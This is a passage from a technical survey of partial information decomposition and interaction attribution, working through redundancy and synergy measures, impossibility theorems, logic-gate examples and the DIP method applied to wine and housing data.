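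The shared-exclusions measure I^sx is based on what two observers, each seeing one source, would both know. If one sees X₁ = x₁ and the other sees X₂ = x₂, both know that "X₁ = x₁ or X₂ = x₂" is true. In the AND gate with both inputs at 1, this statement raises the probability of the actual output from ¼ to ⅓. With both at 0, it raises the probability from ¾ to 1. When the inputs differ, it lowers the probability from ¾ to ⅔. I^sx is the average base-2 logarithm of the ratio of new to old probability over the four equally likely input pairs, which is 0.123 bits.

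The next table adds a second test, the two-bit copy, in which the target is simply the pair (X₁,X₂) of independent fair bits.

| Measure | What it treats as shared | AND gate | Two-bit copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hi-Fi | Redundancy in excess of synergy | 0 | 0 |
| I_dep | At least the dependence that the target alone would create between the sources | 0.082 | 0 |
| BROJA | What one source could supply in place of the other | 0.311 | 0 |
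| I_min | Equal amounts about the same outcome | 0.311 | 1 |
| MMI | Equal amounts in total | 0.311 | 1 |
| I_ccs | Pointwise changes in the same direction | 0.10 | 0 |
| I± | The smaller value of each surprisal term | 0.56 | 1 |
| I^sx | What follows from either observation | 0.123 | 0.415 |

For the AND gate, I± reports more redundancy than either input has information, so each input gets −0.25 bits of unique information.

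Van Santen and colleagues compared the measures on 800 random distributions. The order Hi-Fi, I_dep, BROJA, MMI held every time, as their proof requires. For binary variables, BROJA's median position was at the upper end of the segment, while I_dep typically stayed within the lowest quarter. The signed measures produced a negative atom in 26% to 97% of cases, depending on the measure and the type of distribution. A widely used software package missed the BROJA optimum by more than 0.001 bits in 24% to 65% of cases, and by up to 0.21 bits, as large as many of the differences between measures.

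For normally distributed variables with a single target variable, BROJA, I_min and MMI all give the same redundancy value, at the upper end of the possible range, so their agreement is not evidence that the redundancy is real.

### Antichains and the redundancy lattice

With three sources, coalitions can share information too. X₁ may carry information that X₂ and X₃ reveal only when combined, which is redundant between X₁ and the pair but synergistic within the pair. We describe such an atom by listing the minimal coalitions that give access to it, since any coalition containing one of them also gives access. No coalition in the list contains another, so the list is an antichain. In the usual notation, {1}{23} is the information available from X₁ alone, or from X₂ and X₃ together, but not from X₂ or X₃ alone.

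For two sources, the four antichains {1}{2}, {1}, {2} and {12} correspond to the redundancy, the two unique atoms and the synergy. Three sources have 18 antichains, four have 166, five have 7,579 and six have 7,828,352.

The antichains form a lattice in which α ≤ β if every set in β contains some set in α. For example, {1}{2} lies below {1}, which lies below {12}. Information lower in the lattice is easier to access.

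A redundancy function I∩(α) gives the total information that all the coalitions in α have in common. It includes the atom at α and everything below it:

I∩(α) = Σ π(β), summed over all β ≤ α

where π(β) is the atom at β. This is a cumulative sum over a partial order, so Rota's theorem applies, and Möbius inversion recovers the atoms. For two sources this gives

π({1}{2}) = I∩({1}{2})

π({1}) = I₁ − I∩({1}{2})

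π({2}) = I₂ − I∩({1}{2})

π({12}) = I₁₂ − I₁ − I₂ + I∩({1}{2})

The last line is the pair's dividend plus the redundancy. With three sources, the atom at {1}{23} is

π({1}{23}) = I∩({1}{23}) − I∩({1}{2}) − I∩({1}{3}) + I∩({1}{2}{3})

The final term corrects for the double subtraction of what all three sources share. A fast Möbius transform can do these calculations for larger lattices, but it needs the redundancy function as input.

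The antichains that consist of a single coalition, such as {1} or {23}, form the subset lattice without the empty set. On these, I∩ is the mutual-information game. The game doesn't provide the values of I∩ on antichains with two or more coalitions. There is one such antichain for two sources, 11 for three and 151 for four.

Williams and Beer proposed three axioms for choosing these values:

- Symmetry: the order in which we list the coalitions does not matter.
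- Self-redundancy: the redundancy of a single coalition is its mutual information with the target.
- Monotonicity: adding a coalition to the list never increases the redundancy, and leaves it unchanged if the new coalition contains one already listed.

Antichains suffice because of the second half of monotonicity. If X₁ carries some piece of information, so does any coalition that includes X₁, and listing that coalition as well adds no restriction.

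These axioms still allow many measures. I_min and MMI both satisfy them for any number of sources without producing a negative atom. But Van Santen and colleagues show that all of MMI's nonzero atoms lie on one chain of the lattice, meaning that of any two, one is always below the other. The antichains {1} and {2} are not comparable, so MMI can never assign unique information to two sources at once, even if the target consists of two unrelated parts and each source reveals one of them.

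### Three bits of atoms in two bits of information

The two-bit copy was the first serious problem for I_min. In 2013, Harder, Salge and Polani objected that I_min assigns a full bit of redundancy to the two coins even though one carries information about the first part of the target and the other about the second. I_min does this because each coin carries one bit about every outcome and it compares only the amounts. To fix this, they proposed the identity property, which requires the redundancy to equal I(X₁;X₂) when the target is the pair (X₁,X₂). For independent coins, that is zero.

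Rauh and colleagues proved in 2014 that, with three sources, no measure can combine this property with the Williams–Beer axioms and nonnegative atoms. Their counterexample uses two independent fair bits X₁ and X₂, a third source X₃ = X₁ XOR X₂, and the target Y = (X₁,X₂,X₃).

1. Any two of the sources determine the third. Y therefore contains only 2 bits of information, and every pair of sources carries both.
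2. Up to relabelling, Y is the same variable as (X₁,X₂). These two sources are independent, so the identity property gives them zero redundancy. The same holds for the other two pairs.
3. Each source carries 1 bit about Y and shares none of it with any other single source. But the other two sources together determine that bit, so it belongs to {1}{23}, {2}{13} or {3}{12}.
4. These three atoms have 1 bit each. They add up to 3 bits, but the sources carry only 2.

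If the total has to be 2, the remaining atoms must add up to −1. The inversion assigns this −1 to {12}{13}{23}, because all three pairs carry the same 2 bits and subtracting the three atoms below it leaves 2 − 3 = −1.

Möbius inversion on subsets also produces a −1 here. Each source has value 1, and each pair and the full set have value 2, so the dividends are 1 for each source, 0 for each pair and −1 for the triple. A negative dividend is unremarkable because it only corrects for smaller terms, but a PID atom of −1 bits is hard to interpret because an atom is supposed to be an amount of information.

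Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues (2025), in *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition*, found that the proof works under weaker assumptions than those of Rauh and colleagues. The identity property need only hold for independent sources, monotonicity is unnecessary, and adding sources does not remove the conflict. They also found that step 2 relies on an unstated assumption that relabelling the target's values leaves the atoms unchanged. With two sources, the properties do not conflict, and BROJA satisfies them all.

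They explain the result with a picture of three circles, each with an area of 1 bit, inside a larger circle with an area of 2 bits. The three circles have to overlap, so any nonnegative PID must assign some redundancy to at least one pair of sources, even though the sources are pairwise independent.

### A conflict without the identity property

One could respond by giving up the identity property, which was designed for a special case. The main theorem of Matthias and colleagues, from December 2025, rules this out as a general solution, because it uses only properties that mutual information itself has:

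- Nonnegativity: no atom is negative.
- Invariance: relabelling the values of a source or of the target changes nothing.
- Target chain rule: the redundancy about a target (Y₁,Y₂) is the redundancy about Y₁ plus the average redundancy about Y₂ once Y₁ is known.

No PID has all three properties, even for two sources. The proof defines Z = X₁ XOR X₂ for independent fair bits X₁ and X₂, then computes the redundancy about the target (X₁,Z) in two orders.

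| Order | First part | Second part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₁, then Z | 0, because X₂ carries no information about X₁ | 0, because X₁ is already known and adds nothing about Z | 0 |
| Z, then X₁ | 0, because neither source alone carries information about Z | 1, because once Z is known, each source determines X₁ | 1 |

The targets (X₁,Z) and (Z,X₁) differ only in how we write them down, so invariance requires the same answer for both.

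Any two of the three properties are compatible. I_min is nonnegative and invariant, and I^sx is invariant and obeys the chain rule. To keep nonnegativity and the chain rule, Matthias and colleagues constructed a PID that applies I_min to one component of the target at a time. For the target (X₁,Z) it finds one unique bit in each source, and for (Z,X₁) it finds one bit of redundancy and one of synergy. This measure is unsuitable for practical use because its result depends on the order of the columns in a dataset, but it shows that nonnegativity and the chain rule are compatible.

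Finn and Lizier found a similar conflict in 2018 and saw it as a problem with the identity property, one of their assumptions. But nonnegativity and the chain rule together imply the identity property, so dropping it as an assumption does not remove the conflict.

### Giving up a property

Since no measure can have everything, each one gives something up. Matthias and colleagues list the following properties for measures that are all invariant:

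| Measure | Nonnegative | Target chain rule | Identity property | More than two sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I_min | yes | no | no | yes |
| BROJA | yes | no | yes | no |
| I_ccs | no | no | only for independent sources | yes |
| I± | no | yes | no | yes |
| I^sx | no | yes | no | yes |

They regard invariance as the hardest axiom to give up. Our uncertainty about tomorrow's temperature, for example, should not depend on whether we measure it in Celsius or Fahrenheit.

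Lacking a chain rule matters less if a measure has another clear meaning. BROJA can be interpreted in terms of decisions. If X₁ has no unique information about Y, then no decision that depends on Y would go better with X₁ than with X₂. An analyst who wants to know whether a feature is replaceable may care more about this than about a chain rule for composite targets.

The case for the identity property is also weaker than it looks. If both coins in the two-bit copy show 0, both observers know that at least one coin shows 0. This rules out one of the four outcomes and raises the probability of the actual one from ¼ to ⅓. Independent coins can therefore coherently be said to share information about the pair. I^sx measures this shared information as 0.415 bits, but this argument does not justify the full bit that I_min assigns.

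### Negative atoms as misinformation

Supporters of signed measures accept negative atoms and interpret them as misinformation. Suppose that Y = X₁ XOR X₂ and both inputs are 0, so Y is 0. An observer of either input knows that at least one input is 0. Three input pairs are consistent with this shared knowledge, and only (0,0) gives Y = 0, so the probability of the true output falls from ½ to ⅓. The same happens for every other input pair, so the redundancy under I^sx is log₂(⅔) ≈ −0.585 bits. Each observer also knows the value of a specific input, which brings the probability back to ½, and I^sx counts this gain as positive unique information.

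This interpretation is consistent, but accepting negative atoms does not resolve the conflict with the chain rule. Matthias and colleagues show that their proof still works if nonnegativity is replaced with two much weaker requirements: a source with no information about the target should have zero redundancy with any other source, and two sources that each determine the target should share all the information about it. An invariant measure that obeys the chain rule must violate one of them.

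I^sx and I± both violate the requirement about uninformative sources. In the XOR example, neither input alone carries any information about the output, yet I^sx assigns them nonzero redundancy. If the target is a copy of X₁ and X₂ is an unrelated coin flip, I± assigns X₁ and X₂ one bit of redundancy. That result would mislead someone who wants to know whether two features duplicate each other.

### Changing the sum

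For the example with three sources, *The Whole Is Less than the Sum of Parts* (Lyu, Clark and Raviv, 2025) instead attributes the problem to the rule that atoms must add up to the total. It argues that the three 1-bit atoms are correct but describe a single three-way relation that appears three times in the lattice.

They give a corrected rule for the special case in which the target consists of the three sources themselves. It uses only the ten antichains that include at least one single source. The entropy of X₁ and X₂ together is the sum of eight of these atoms. X₃ then adds only the atom {3}, which is the information the first two sources cannot supply. The joint entropy is therefore the sum of nine atoms and leaves out {3}{12}. Starting with a different pair leaves out {1}{23} or {2}{13} instead, so these three atoms must be equal, and we should count only two of them. In the XOR example,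 this gives a joint entropy of 3 − 1 = 2.

The correction does not extend to arbitrary targets. Lyu, Clark and Raviv (2026) prove in *Structural Impossibility of Antichain-Lattice Partial Information Decomposition* that, for three or more sources, no formula can recover the mutual information from atoms of this kind. They compare two systems. The first combines three independent XOR triples, and its target consists of one bit from each triple, each held by a different source. The second adds the constraint that the third target bit is the XOR of the first two. In both systems the atoms {1}{23}, {2}{13} and {3}{12} are 1 and all others are 0. But the sources carry 3 bits about the target in the first system and 2 in the second, so no function of the atoms can give both totals.

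This result depends on how one assigns the atoms. Lyu and colleagues assign each bit of the target to an atom according to which coalitions can recover it, and ignore dependence between the bits. A PID that keeps the ordinary sum must assign different atoms to the two systems, for instance by including a −1 in the second. The theorem shows that this intuitive way of labelling bits cannot support a decomposition, but the theorem doesn't rule out decompositions that start from the sum.

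Matthias and colleagues reject any change to the sum. Information that X₁ carries about the target is either also available from X₂ or it is not, so if Red and Un₁ do not add up to I₁, at least one of them cannot be what its name implies. Lyu and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion and suggest adding explicit relations between atoms, perhaps as a hypergraph. In *Multivariate Partial Information Decomposition* they also define unique and synergistic information without the lattice. These measures avoid the contradiction but no longer account for all of the mutual information.

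### Reporting shared bounds

Van Santen and colleagues recommend reporting what all nonnegative decompositions have in common. For two sources, this means the co-information and the length of the segment. In the AND gate, every nonnegative PID has between 0.189 and 0.5 bits of synergy and at most 0.311 bits of redundancy, so an analyst can claim that there is synergy without choosing a measure. If I₁ is greater than I₂, every nonnegative PID gives X₁ at least I₁ − I₂ bits of unique information. Whether the weaker source has unique information depends on the measure, unless the segment has length zero.

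The lower end of the segment assigns the least possible redundancy and synergy but the most possible unique information, and the upper end does the reverse, so neither is cautious in every respect. This matters for MMI, which is popular because it is simple. In simulations where two binary features affected the log-odds of an outcome additively, MMI gave synergy of more than 1% of the total information in 86% of cases. On average, 68% of this synergy was overlap, which another nonnegative measure could set to zero.

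Comparing several measures is a weaker check than one might expect. They can give different amounts of synergy, but they always give the same answer on whether synergy exceeds redundancy, because that depends only on the sign of the co-information, which is the same for all of them.

Bounds for a given distribution also remain possible where the impossibility theorems apply, because those theorems concern rules that must work for every distribution, and because MMI guarantees that at least one nonnegative decomposition always exists. With more sources, the unique information of X₁ is at most the smallest value of I(X₁;Y | X_T) over all coalitions T of other sources, including the empty one, and at least I₁ minus the information that all the other sources together carry about Y.

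However, the lower limits for different pairs of sources may be impossible to reach at the same time. Van Santen and colleagues tested whether one nonnegative PID could have zero overlap between each source and every group of the others. This was impossible for 21% to 79% of random three-source distributions, depending on the type, and for 51% to 100% of four-source ones.

In the XOR example with target (X₁,X₂,X₃), the bounds show that no source has unique information and that no information requires all three sources together. The redundancy of any one pair can be zero, but the redundancies of the three pairs must add up to at least 1 bit. A nonnegative PID can assign that bit to any one pair or divide it among the three.

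## The same logic gates under all four methods

Logic gates on two bits are small enough that we can compute all four decompositions by hand and see where they differ. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, an OR gate if at least one is, and an XOR gate if exactly one is. As polynomials in the two bits, they are:

AND = x₁x₂

OR = x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂

XOR = x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂

The gate is the model. To begin with, its inputs are independent fair bits, and we explain its output at (1,1) with a baseline of (0,0).

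### The OR gate step by step

With baseline removal, a missing bit becomes 0. The empty coalition then has value 0 and the other three have value 1. Each bit's dividend is 1 − 0 = 1, and the pair's dividend is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1.

Marginal removal replaces a missing bit with a fair coin flip. If both bits are missing, OR outputs 1 three quarters of the time. If we keep either bit at 1, OR always outputs 1. The constant is therefore ¾, each main effect is 1 − ¾ = ¼, and the interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + ¾ = −¼. Conditional removal gives the same terms because the bits are independent.

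At the other three inputs, these terms change sign but not size, so each main effect and the interaction has variance 1/16. The three variances add up to 3/16, the variance of an output that equals 1 three quarters of the time. The interaction accounts for one third of this total.

In the information game, OR has the same values as AND, because it is an AND gate with the labels 0 and 1 swapped on both inputs and the output, so the pair's dividend is again 0.811 − 0.311 − 0.311 = 0.189 bits.

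Any PID that does not depend on labels must also give the two gates the same atoms, because it cannot distinguish mechanisms whose probability distributions differ only by relabelling (Liardi, Down and colleagues, 2026, *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*).

| Quantity | AND | OR | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline dividend of the pair | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| Baseline dividend of each bit | 0 | 1 | 1 |
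| Shapley value of each bit (baseline) | ½ | ½ | 0 |
| Marginal ANOVA term of the pair | ¼ | −¼ | −½ |
| Marginal ANOVA term of each bit | ¼ | ¼ | 0 |
| Interaction's share of the output variance | ⅓ | ⅓ | 1 |
| Information dividend of the pair, in bits | 0.189 | 0.189 | 1 |
| Redundancy in nonnegative PIDs, in bits | 0 to 0.311 | 0 to 0.311 | 0 |
| Synergy in nonnegative PIDs, in bits | 0.189 to 0.5 | 0.189 to 0.5 | 1 |

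The baseline dividends of the pair are the coefficients of x₁x₂ in the three polynomials. For any other input and baseline, the dividend is the coefficient times (x₁ − b₁)(x₂ − b₂). For these polynomials, marginal removal of independent fair bits is equivalent to using a baseline of (½,½), so its pair terms are a quarter as large.

### Interaction indices on larger gates

With two features, every order-2 interaction index assigns the pair its full dividend, but the indices can assign different values to single bits. SII and Banzhaf assign each bit its Shapley value (½, ½ and 0 for the three gates), while k-SII, Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap assign each bit its dividend (0, 1 and 1).

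With three inputs, the indices can give the same pair different scores. Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, study the XOR of three bits and measure how much each coalition reduces the squared error. If any bit is missing, the output is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and the expected error is ½, so the only nonzero dividend is ½ for the triple. They find that SII gives each pair a score of magnitude ¼, while Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap give it zero. The zeros are correct if the explanation includes a term for the triple. If the explanation only goes up to pairs, Shapley-Taylor gives each pair 1/6 and Faith-Shap gives it ¼.

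Four inputs are enough for the signs to differ. One example is a gate that outputs 1 when at least two of its four input bits are 1, again with a baseline of zeros.

| Score of each pair | Value |
|---|---|
| Dividend | 1 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 1/6 |
| SII and k-SII | 0 |
| Faith-Shap | −1/10 |
| Banzhaf | −1/4 |

If neither of the other two bits is present, the gate needs both members of the pair, and the pair's discrete derivative is +1. If one other bit is present, either member is enough, and the derivative is −1. If both others are present, it is 0. The sign of the score depends on how heavily the index weights small coalitions. *High Dimensional Model Explanations* (2020) uses threshold gates of this kind to argue for the Banzhaf index, on the grounds that SII misses the interaction and Shapley-Taylor can get its sign wrong. But a positive score is also correct if we want to know what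 the two bits do when no others are present.

### Why OR looks both redundant and synergistic

Negative scores are usually read as redundancy and positive scores as synergy, so OR is redundant in the local game and net synergistic in the information game. Both results are correct, because the local score describes only the output at (1,1), where one bit is enough to raise the output to 1 and the other adds nothing. The information score covers all four inputs, and compares how much information the two bits jointly give about the output with the sum of what each gives alone.

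We can see how these answers fit together by calculating the pointwise information, log₂[p(y|x)/p(y)], for each input to the OR gate.

| Input | Output | X₁ alone | X₂ alone | Both | Information dividend of the pair | Marginal ANOVA term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | −¼ |
| (0,1) | 1 | −0.585 | 0.415 | 0.415 | 0.585 | ¼ |
| (1,0) | 1 | 0.415 | −0.585 | 0.415 | 0.585 | ¼ |
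| (1,1) | 1 | 0.415 | 0.415 | 0.415 | −0.415 | −¼ |

At (1,1), the information dividend is negative too, because both bits give the same information. At the two mixed inputs it is positive, because the bit that equals 0 makes the true output seem less likely and the other bit corrects this. The four dividends average 0.189.

As Jansma notes, this average cannot be negative for any gate with independent inputs, so the positive value for OR partly reflects the inputs' independence. The positive sign also doesn't depend on using information as the measure. In the sensitivity game, the pair's dividend is 1/16 for AND and OR and 1/4 for XOR, and the risk game with squared error gives the same values.

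The sign of a local score also depends on which output we explain. A classifier built on OR outputs OR for class 1 and 1 − OR for class 0. The pair's baseline dividend is −1 for class 1 and +1 for class 0, while its information dividend is the same for both.

When one bit is already 1, setting the other to 1 leaves OR's output unchanged but switches XOR's back to 0. Because the second bit reverses the first bit's effect in XOR, knowing only one bit gives no information about the output. XOR's dividend of −2 therefore doesn't mean that it is twice as redundant as OR, whose dividend is −1.

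Information theory can also distinguish AND from OR if we do not average over inputs. Jansma applies Möbius inversion to the log-probabilities of the joint states of the inputs and output, for gates that occasionally make errors. With equal error rates, the three-way interactions of AND, OR and XOR are in the ratio 1 : −1 : −2, the same ratio as their baseline dividends. The three-way interaction is the discrete derivative, over both inputs, of the log-odds of an output of 1. These log-odds are a constant multiple of 2F − 1, where F is the gate's correct output, so the interaction is a constant multiple of the gate's dividend.

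A different method assigns no interaction to AND. In *Information Decomposition Based on Cooperative Game Theory*, Ay, Polani and Virgo (2019) treat each set of inputs as a player that can join a coalition only after all its subsets have joined. To value a coalition, they make the distribution as random as possible while preserving the relations among the inputs and between each of the coalition's sets and the output, then measure the information that remains. A version of the Shapley value then averages the value each set adds over the permitted orders of joining.

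For XOR, the pair receives the whole bit. For AND, it receives nothing and each input receives 0.406 bits, because the relations between pairs of variables already determine the gate. We know from these relations that the output is 0 whenever either input is 0, so an output of 1 can occur only at (1,1). That output and that input each occur a quarter of the time, so they must always occur together. In this decomposition, the pair's share measures whether we need a three-way relation to describe the gate.

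### Duplicated bits

Now suppose that both inputs are copies of a single fair coin flip, so X₁ = X₂. Only (0,0) and (1,1) can then occur, and on both, AND and OR give the same output as a model that ignores the second bit and returns x₁. XOR always outputs 0. The table shows the pair's scores at (1,1).

| Method | AND | OR | x₁ only | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline dividend | 1 | −1 | 0 | −2 |
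| Marginal ANOVA term | ½ | −½ | 0 | −1 |
| Conditional ANOVA term | −½ | −½ | −½ | 0 |
| Information dividend, in bits | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| PID redundancy, in bits | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| PID synergy, in bits | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Baseline removal gives the same results as before because it uses only the gate, the input and the baseline. With conditional removal, the first three models output ½ on average when both bits are missing. Keeping either bit reveals the other and raises the value to 1, so the interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + ½ = −½. The output of these three models is also a copy of the coin, so the information dividend is −1 bit. Van Santen and colleagues show that every nonnegative PID contains only redundancy in this case.

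Only baseline and marginal removal distinguish AND, OR and x₁, because only they evaluate the gates at the mixed inputs (0,1) and (1,0), which never occur in the data.

The conditional term also depends on the input. It is −½ at (1,1) but +½ at (0,0), although the bits are equally redundant in both cases. *InstaSHAP* uses a single criterion for all inputs, classifying an interaction as synergistic if its ANOVA term covaries positively with the model's output and as redundant if it covaries negatively. For AND and OR, the covariance is 1/16 with independent bits and −¼ with duplicated ones. These signs match those of the information dividend.

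Between these extremes, suppose that the two bits agree with probability q, with both matching pairs equally likely and both mixed pairs equally likely. The information dividend for AND and OR is then

H(q) − H(q/2)

where H(p) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p. As q rises from ½ to 1, the dividend falls from 0.189 to −1. It passes through zero at q = ⅔, where redundancy and synergy cancel.

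With duplicated bits, the redundancy comes from the inputs, while any redundancy in an AND gate with independent inputs must come from the gate. *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* (2012) calls these source redundancy and mechanistic redundancy. *Invariant components of synergy, redundancy, and unique information among three variables* (2017) separates the two in an AND gate whose inputs range from identical to independent. As the inputs become independent, source redundancy falls steadily from 1 bit to zero, but some mechanistic redundancy remains.

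Whether mechanistic redundancy should count is disputed. *Unique Information via Dependency Constraints* (2017) explains that no PID can include it and also meet two conditions. The first is that independent coins share no information about the pair (X₁,X₂), and the second is that taking a function of the target never increases redundancy. AND is a function of that pair, so under these conditions its inputs can share no information about its output. BROJA includes mechanistic redundancy and violates the second condition, while Hi-Fi never assigns redundancy to independent inputs.

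### Where the differences come from

Replacing AND with OR reverses the sign of the pair's baseline and marginal scores, whether the bits are independent or duplicated. It does not change the variance shares or the information measures. Replacing AND with XOR changes all of these quantities.

Changing the input distribution by duplicating the bits leaves the baseline scores unchanged and doubles the marginal scores of the pair. For AND, it also turns the conditional term and the information dividend from positive to negative. The same two features can therefore correctly have a positive baseline score, because the model outputs 1 only when both are 1, and a negative information dividend, because each feature predicts the other in the data.

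**The chosen input and baseline** affect only local scores. For AND at (1,0), the pair's dividend is 0 with a baseline of (0,0), because the second bit already has its baseline value. With a baseline of (0,1), the dividend is −1, the same as for OR in the main table.

**The quantity decomposed.** Even with everything else fixed, the interaction in an OR gate with independent bits can be measured as −¼ of a unit of output at (1,1), one third of the variance, or 0.189 bits of synergy minus redundancy. No choice of baseline can reconcile these numbers, because the first describes a single prediction and the other two describe how the output varies across all four inputs.

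## Why one signed score cannot separate redundancy from synergy

An OR gate with independent inputs and a model with duplicated inputs can both give a negative interaction score, but for different reasons. In the OR gate, either input is enough to produce the output, while duplicated inputs predict each other whatever the model does with them. A single score cannot distinguish these cases, and if there is also synergy, the score may be zero or positive.

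### Two kinds of redundancy

A model has mechanistic redundancy when its parts (inputs or internal components) can substitute for each other, and source redundancy when correlated inputs carry the same information. Either can occur without the other. An OR gate with independent fair bits has only mechanistic redundancy. The sum x₁ + x₂ of two identical bits has only source redundancy, because each bit adds 1 to the output whether or not the other is present. The table shows each method's results for the pair, with local scores taken at (1,1).

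| Method | OR, independent bits | x₁ + x₂, identical bits |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline dividend | −1 | 0 |
| Marginal ANOVA term | −¼ | 0 |
| Conditional ANOVA term | −¼ | −1 |
| Information dividend, in bits | 0.189 | −1 |
| BROJA redundancy, in bits | 0.311 | 1 |

Dividends computed with baseline or marginal removal depend only on the mechanism here, while those computed with conditional removal also depend on source redundancy. The information dividend falls as source redundancy increases, but mechanistic redundancy alone never makes it negative. BROJA redundancy is positive in both cases but doesn't distinguish source redundancy from mechanistic redundancy.

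*MinShap* (Zheng and Raskutti, 2026) defines redundancy separately for inputs and internal units. An input is redundant if it adds nothing to the prediction once all the other inputs are known. An internal unit, such as one feature of a sparse autoencoder (a network that rewrites a model's activations as a small number of active features), is redundant if restoring it leaves the model's internal representation unchanged. This test is stricter than asking whether one unit can substitute for another, because two units can change the representation in different ways and still have the same effect on the output.

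### Different models with the same values

König, Günther and von Luxburg (2024), in *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution*, give an example in which interaction and correlation cancel exactly. The target is

Y = X₁ + X₂ + cX₁X₂

where the features are normally distributed with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation β. The value of a coalition is its predictive power, the variance of Y that the best predictor can explain with only those features:

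v(S) = Var(E[Y | X_S])

Both features together explain everything, so

v({1,2}) = Var(Y) = 2 + 2β + c²(1 + β²)

If we know only X₁, the expected value of X₂ is βX₁, and the best prediction is (1 + β)X₁ + cβX₁². The square of X₁ has variance 2 and is uncorrelated with X₁ itself. This gives

v({1}) = (1 + β)² + 2c²β²

and X₂ has the same value by symmetry.

| Case | v({1}) | v({2}) | v({1,2}) | As shares of the variance |
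|---|---|---|---|---|
| c = 0, β = 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | ½, ½, 1 |
| c = √6, β = 0.5 | 5.25 | 5.25 | 10.5 | ½, ½, 1 |

One target is a sum of independent features, and the other has a strong interaction and a strong correlation. Their normalised values are the same for every coalition, so every index computed from those values is also the same. For both targets, each feature has a Shapley value of ½ and the pair's dividend is zero. Multiplying the additive target by √5.25 makes the raw values equal too, so the match is not caused by normalising.

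The cancellation also happens with other numbers. The pair dividend is the joint value minus the single values, which equals c²(1 − 3β²) − 2β(1 + β), so for any correlation β between 0 and about 0.577, some value of c makes it zero. When β is 0.2, c is about 0.74.

König and colleagues also constructed three targets with squared terms, each with a correlation of 0.5 and shares of about 0.7, 0.3 and 1. Their formulas imply that the interaction accounts for none of the variance in one target, about 10% in another and about 27% in the third.

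The local game with a baseline of zero can still tell such models apart, because the pair's dividend is √6·x₁x₂ for the target with the product and 0 for the plain sum. But this dividend does not depend on the correlation between the features, so it captures their interaction in the model but not their redundancy.

### Separating interactions from dependence

To get both halves, König and colleagues use the prediction function as well as the values of coalitions. Their method, DIP (disentangling interactions and dependencies), compares two groups of features, such as one feature and all the others:

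1. Compute the cooperative impact, which is the predictive power of both groups together minus the predictive power of each. With two features, this is the pair's dividend.
2. Fit the best predictor of the form g₁ + g₂, where g₁ uses only the first group and g₂ only the second. Each part may contain interactions within its own group.
3. Subtract this from the full predictor. The remainder h is the pure interaction between the groups. Its average is zero given either group, so it contributes nothing to the predictive power of either alone. For two single features, it is the interaction term of generalized ANOVA.
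4. Split the cooperative impact into Var(h), the interaction surplus, minus a dependence term.

The dependence term is

Dep = Var(E[g₁ | X₂]) + Var(E[g₂ | X₁]) + 2Cov(g₁, g₂)

where X₁ and X₂ now stand for the two groups. The two variances measure how well each group can predict the other's contribution, which König and colleagues call cross-predictability. The split works because h is uncorrelated with both g₁ and g₂. The full predictor therefore has variance Var(g₁) + Var(g₂) + 2Cov(g₁, g₂) + Var(h). The first group alone explains Var(g₁) + Var(E[g₂ | X₁]) + 2Cov(g₁, g₂), and the second group's formula is the same with the roles swapped. Subtracting both leaves Var(h) − Dep.

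In the example with c = √6, the interaction surplus is c²(1 − β²)²/(1 + β²) = 2.7. The cross-predictability (0.74) and the covariance part (1.96) also add up to 2.7.

| Share of the variance | c = 0, β = 0 | c = √6, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Each feature alone | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Interaction surplus | 0 | 0.26 |
| Cross-predictability | 0 | −0.07 |
| Covariance | 0 | −0.19 |
| Total | 1 | 1 |

Dependent features can also explain more together than the sum of what they explain separately. In another of their examples, students gain 4 exam points for doing homework and 2 for attending a review session. Half the students do the homework and half attend the session, but those who do the homework tend to skip the session, so only 25% do both or neither. Homework alone explains a variance of 2.25. Attendance alone explains nothing, because students average 3 points whether or not they attend. Together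 the features explain 3. The cooperative impact is +0.75 without any interaction, because the negative covariance (−2) outweighs the cross-predictability (1.25).

In the information game, this pair's dividend has the opposite sign. A score of 2 or 6 occurs only with attendance and a score of 0 or 4 only without it, so attendance provides one bit of information about the score even though it doesn't change the average. Homework also provides one bit, and the two together provide 1.811 bits, so the pair's dividend is −0.189 bits.

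DIP separates interaction from dependence, but it doesn't detect mechanistic redundancy. König and colleagues apply it to the target 8·(X₁ OR X₂) − 1, with bits that agree 75% of the time, and find an interaction surplus of 3 and a dependence term of 6. Replacing OR with AND only reverses the sign of h, which doesn't affect the surplus because the surplus is a variance and cannot be negative. It is therefore 3 whether either input is enough (OR) or both are needed (AND).

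### Wine quality and house prices

König and colleagues used DIP on real data to explain LOCO (leave-one-covariate-out) scores. A feature's LOCO score measures how much predictive power a model loses without that feature, and it equals the feature's predictive power alone plus its cooperative impact with all the others. They fitted explainable boosting machines, additive models that can include chosen interactions, and tested them on held-out data.

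For about 6,500 wines with ten chemical measurements, citric acidity had a LOCO score near zero. DIP showed that it was one of the best predictors of quality on its own, but other features, mainly volatile acidity, could replace it. Residual sugar had one of the highest LOCO scores but predicted little alone. Its score came mostly from dependence that increased joint predictive power, as in the homework example. Sugar makes wine denser (correlation 0.55), but sugar and density have opposite relationships with quality. The correlation between sugar and quality was −0.03 overall and averaged +0.17 among wines of similar density.

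In the California housing data, which covers 20,433 districts, longitude and latitude had the highest LOCO scores, mostly because of interactions. Income and proximity to the ocean were useful alone but had low scores because they shared predictive power with other features. A low LOCO score can therefore mean either that a feature is uninformative or that other features can replace it. These results describe what the fitted models could learn from the data. If the additive model fits badly, DIP counts some of the missing main effects as interaction.

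### Variance and covariance terms

*InstaSHAP* also uses two numbers for each set of features S, but computes them from the ANOVA terms f_S under conditional removal. They are the variance V_S = Var[f_S(X)] and the covariance with the model's output, C_S = Cov[F(X), f_S(X)]. The two are equal when the features are independent. When the features are correlated, an interaction exists if V_S is positive, and the sign of C_S determines whether it is classed as synergistic or redundant.

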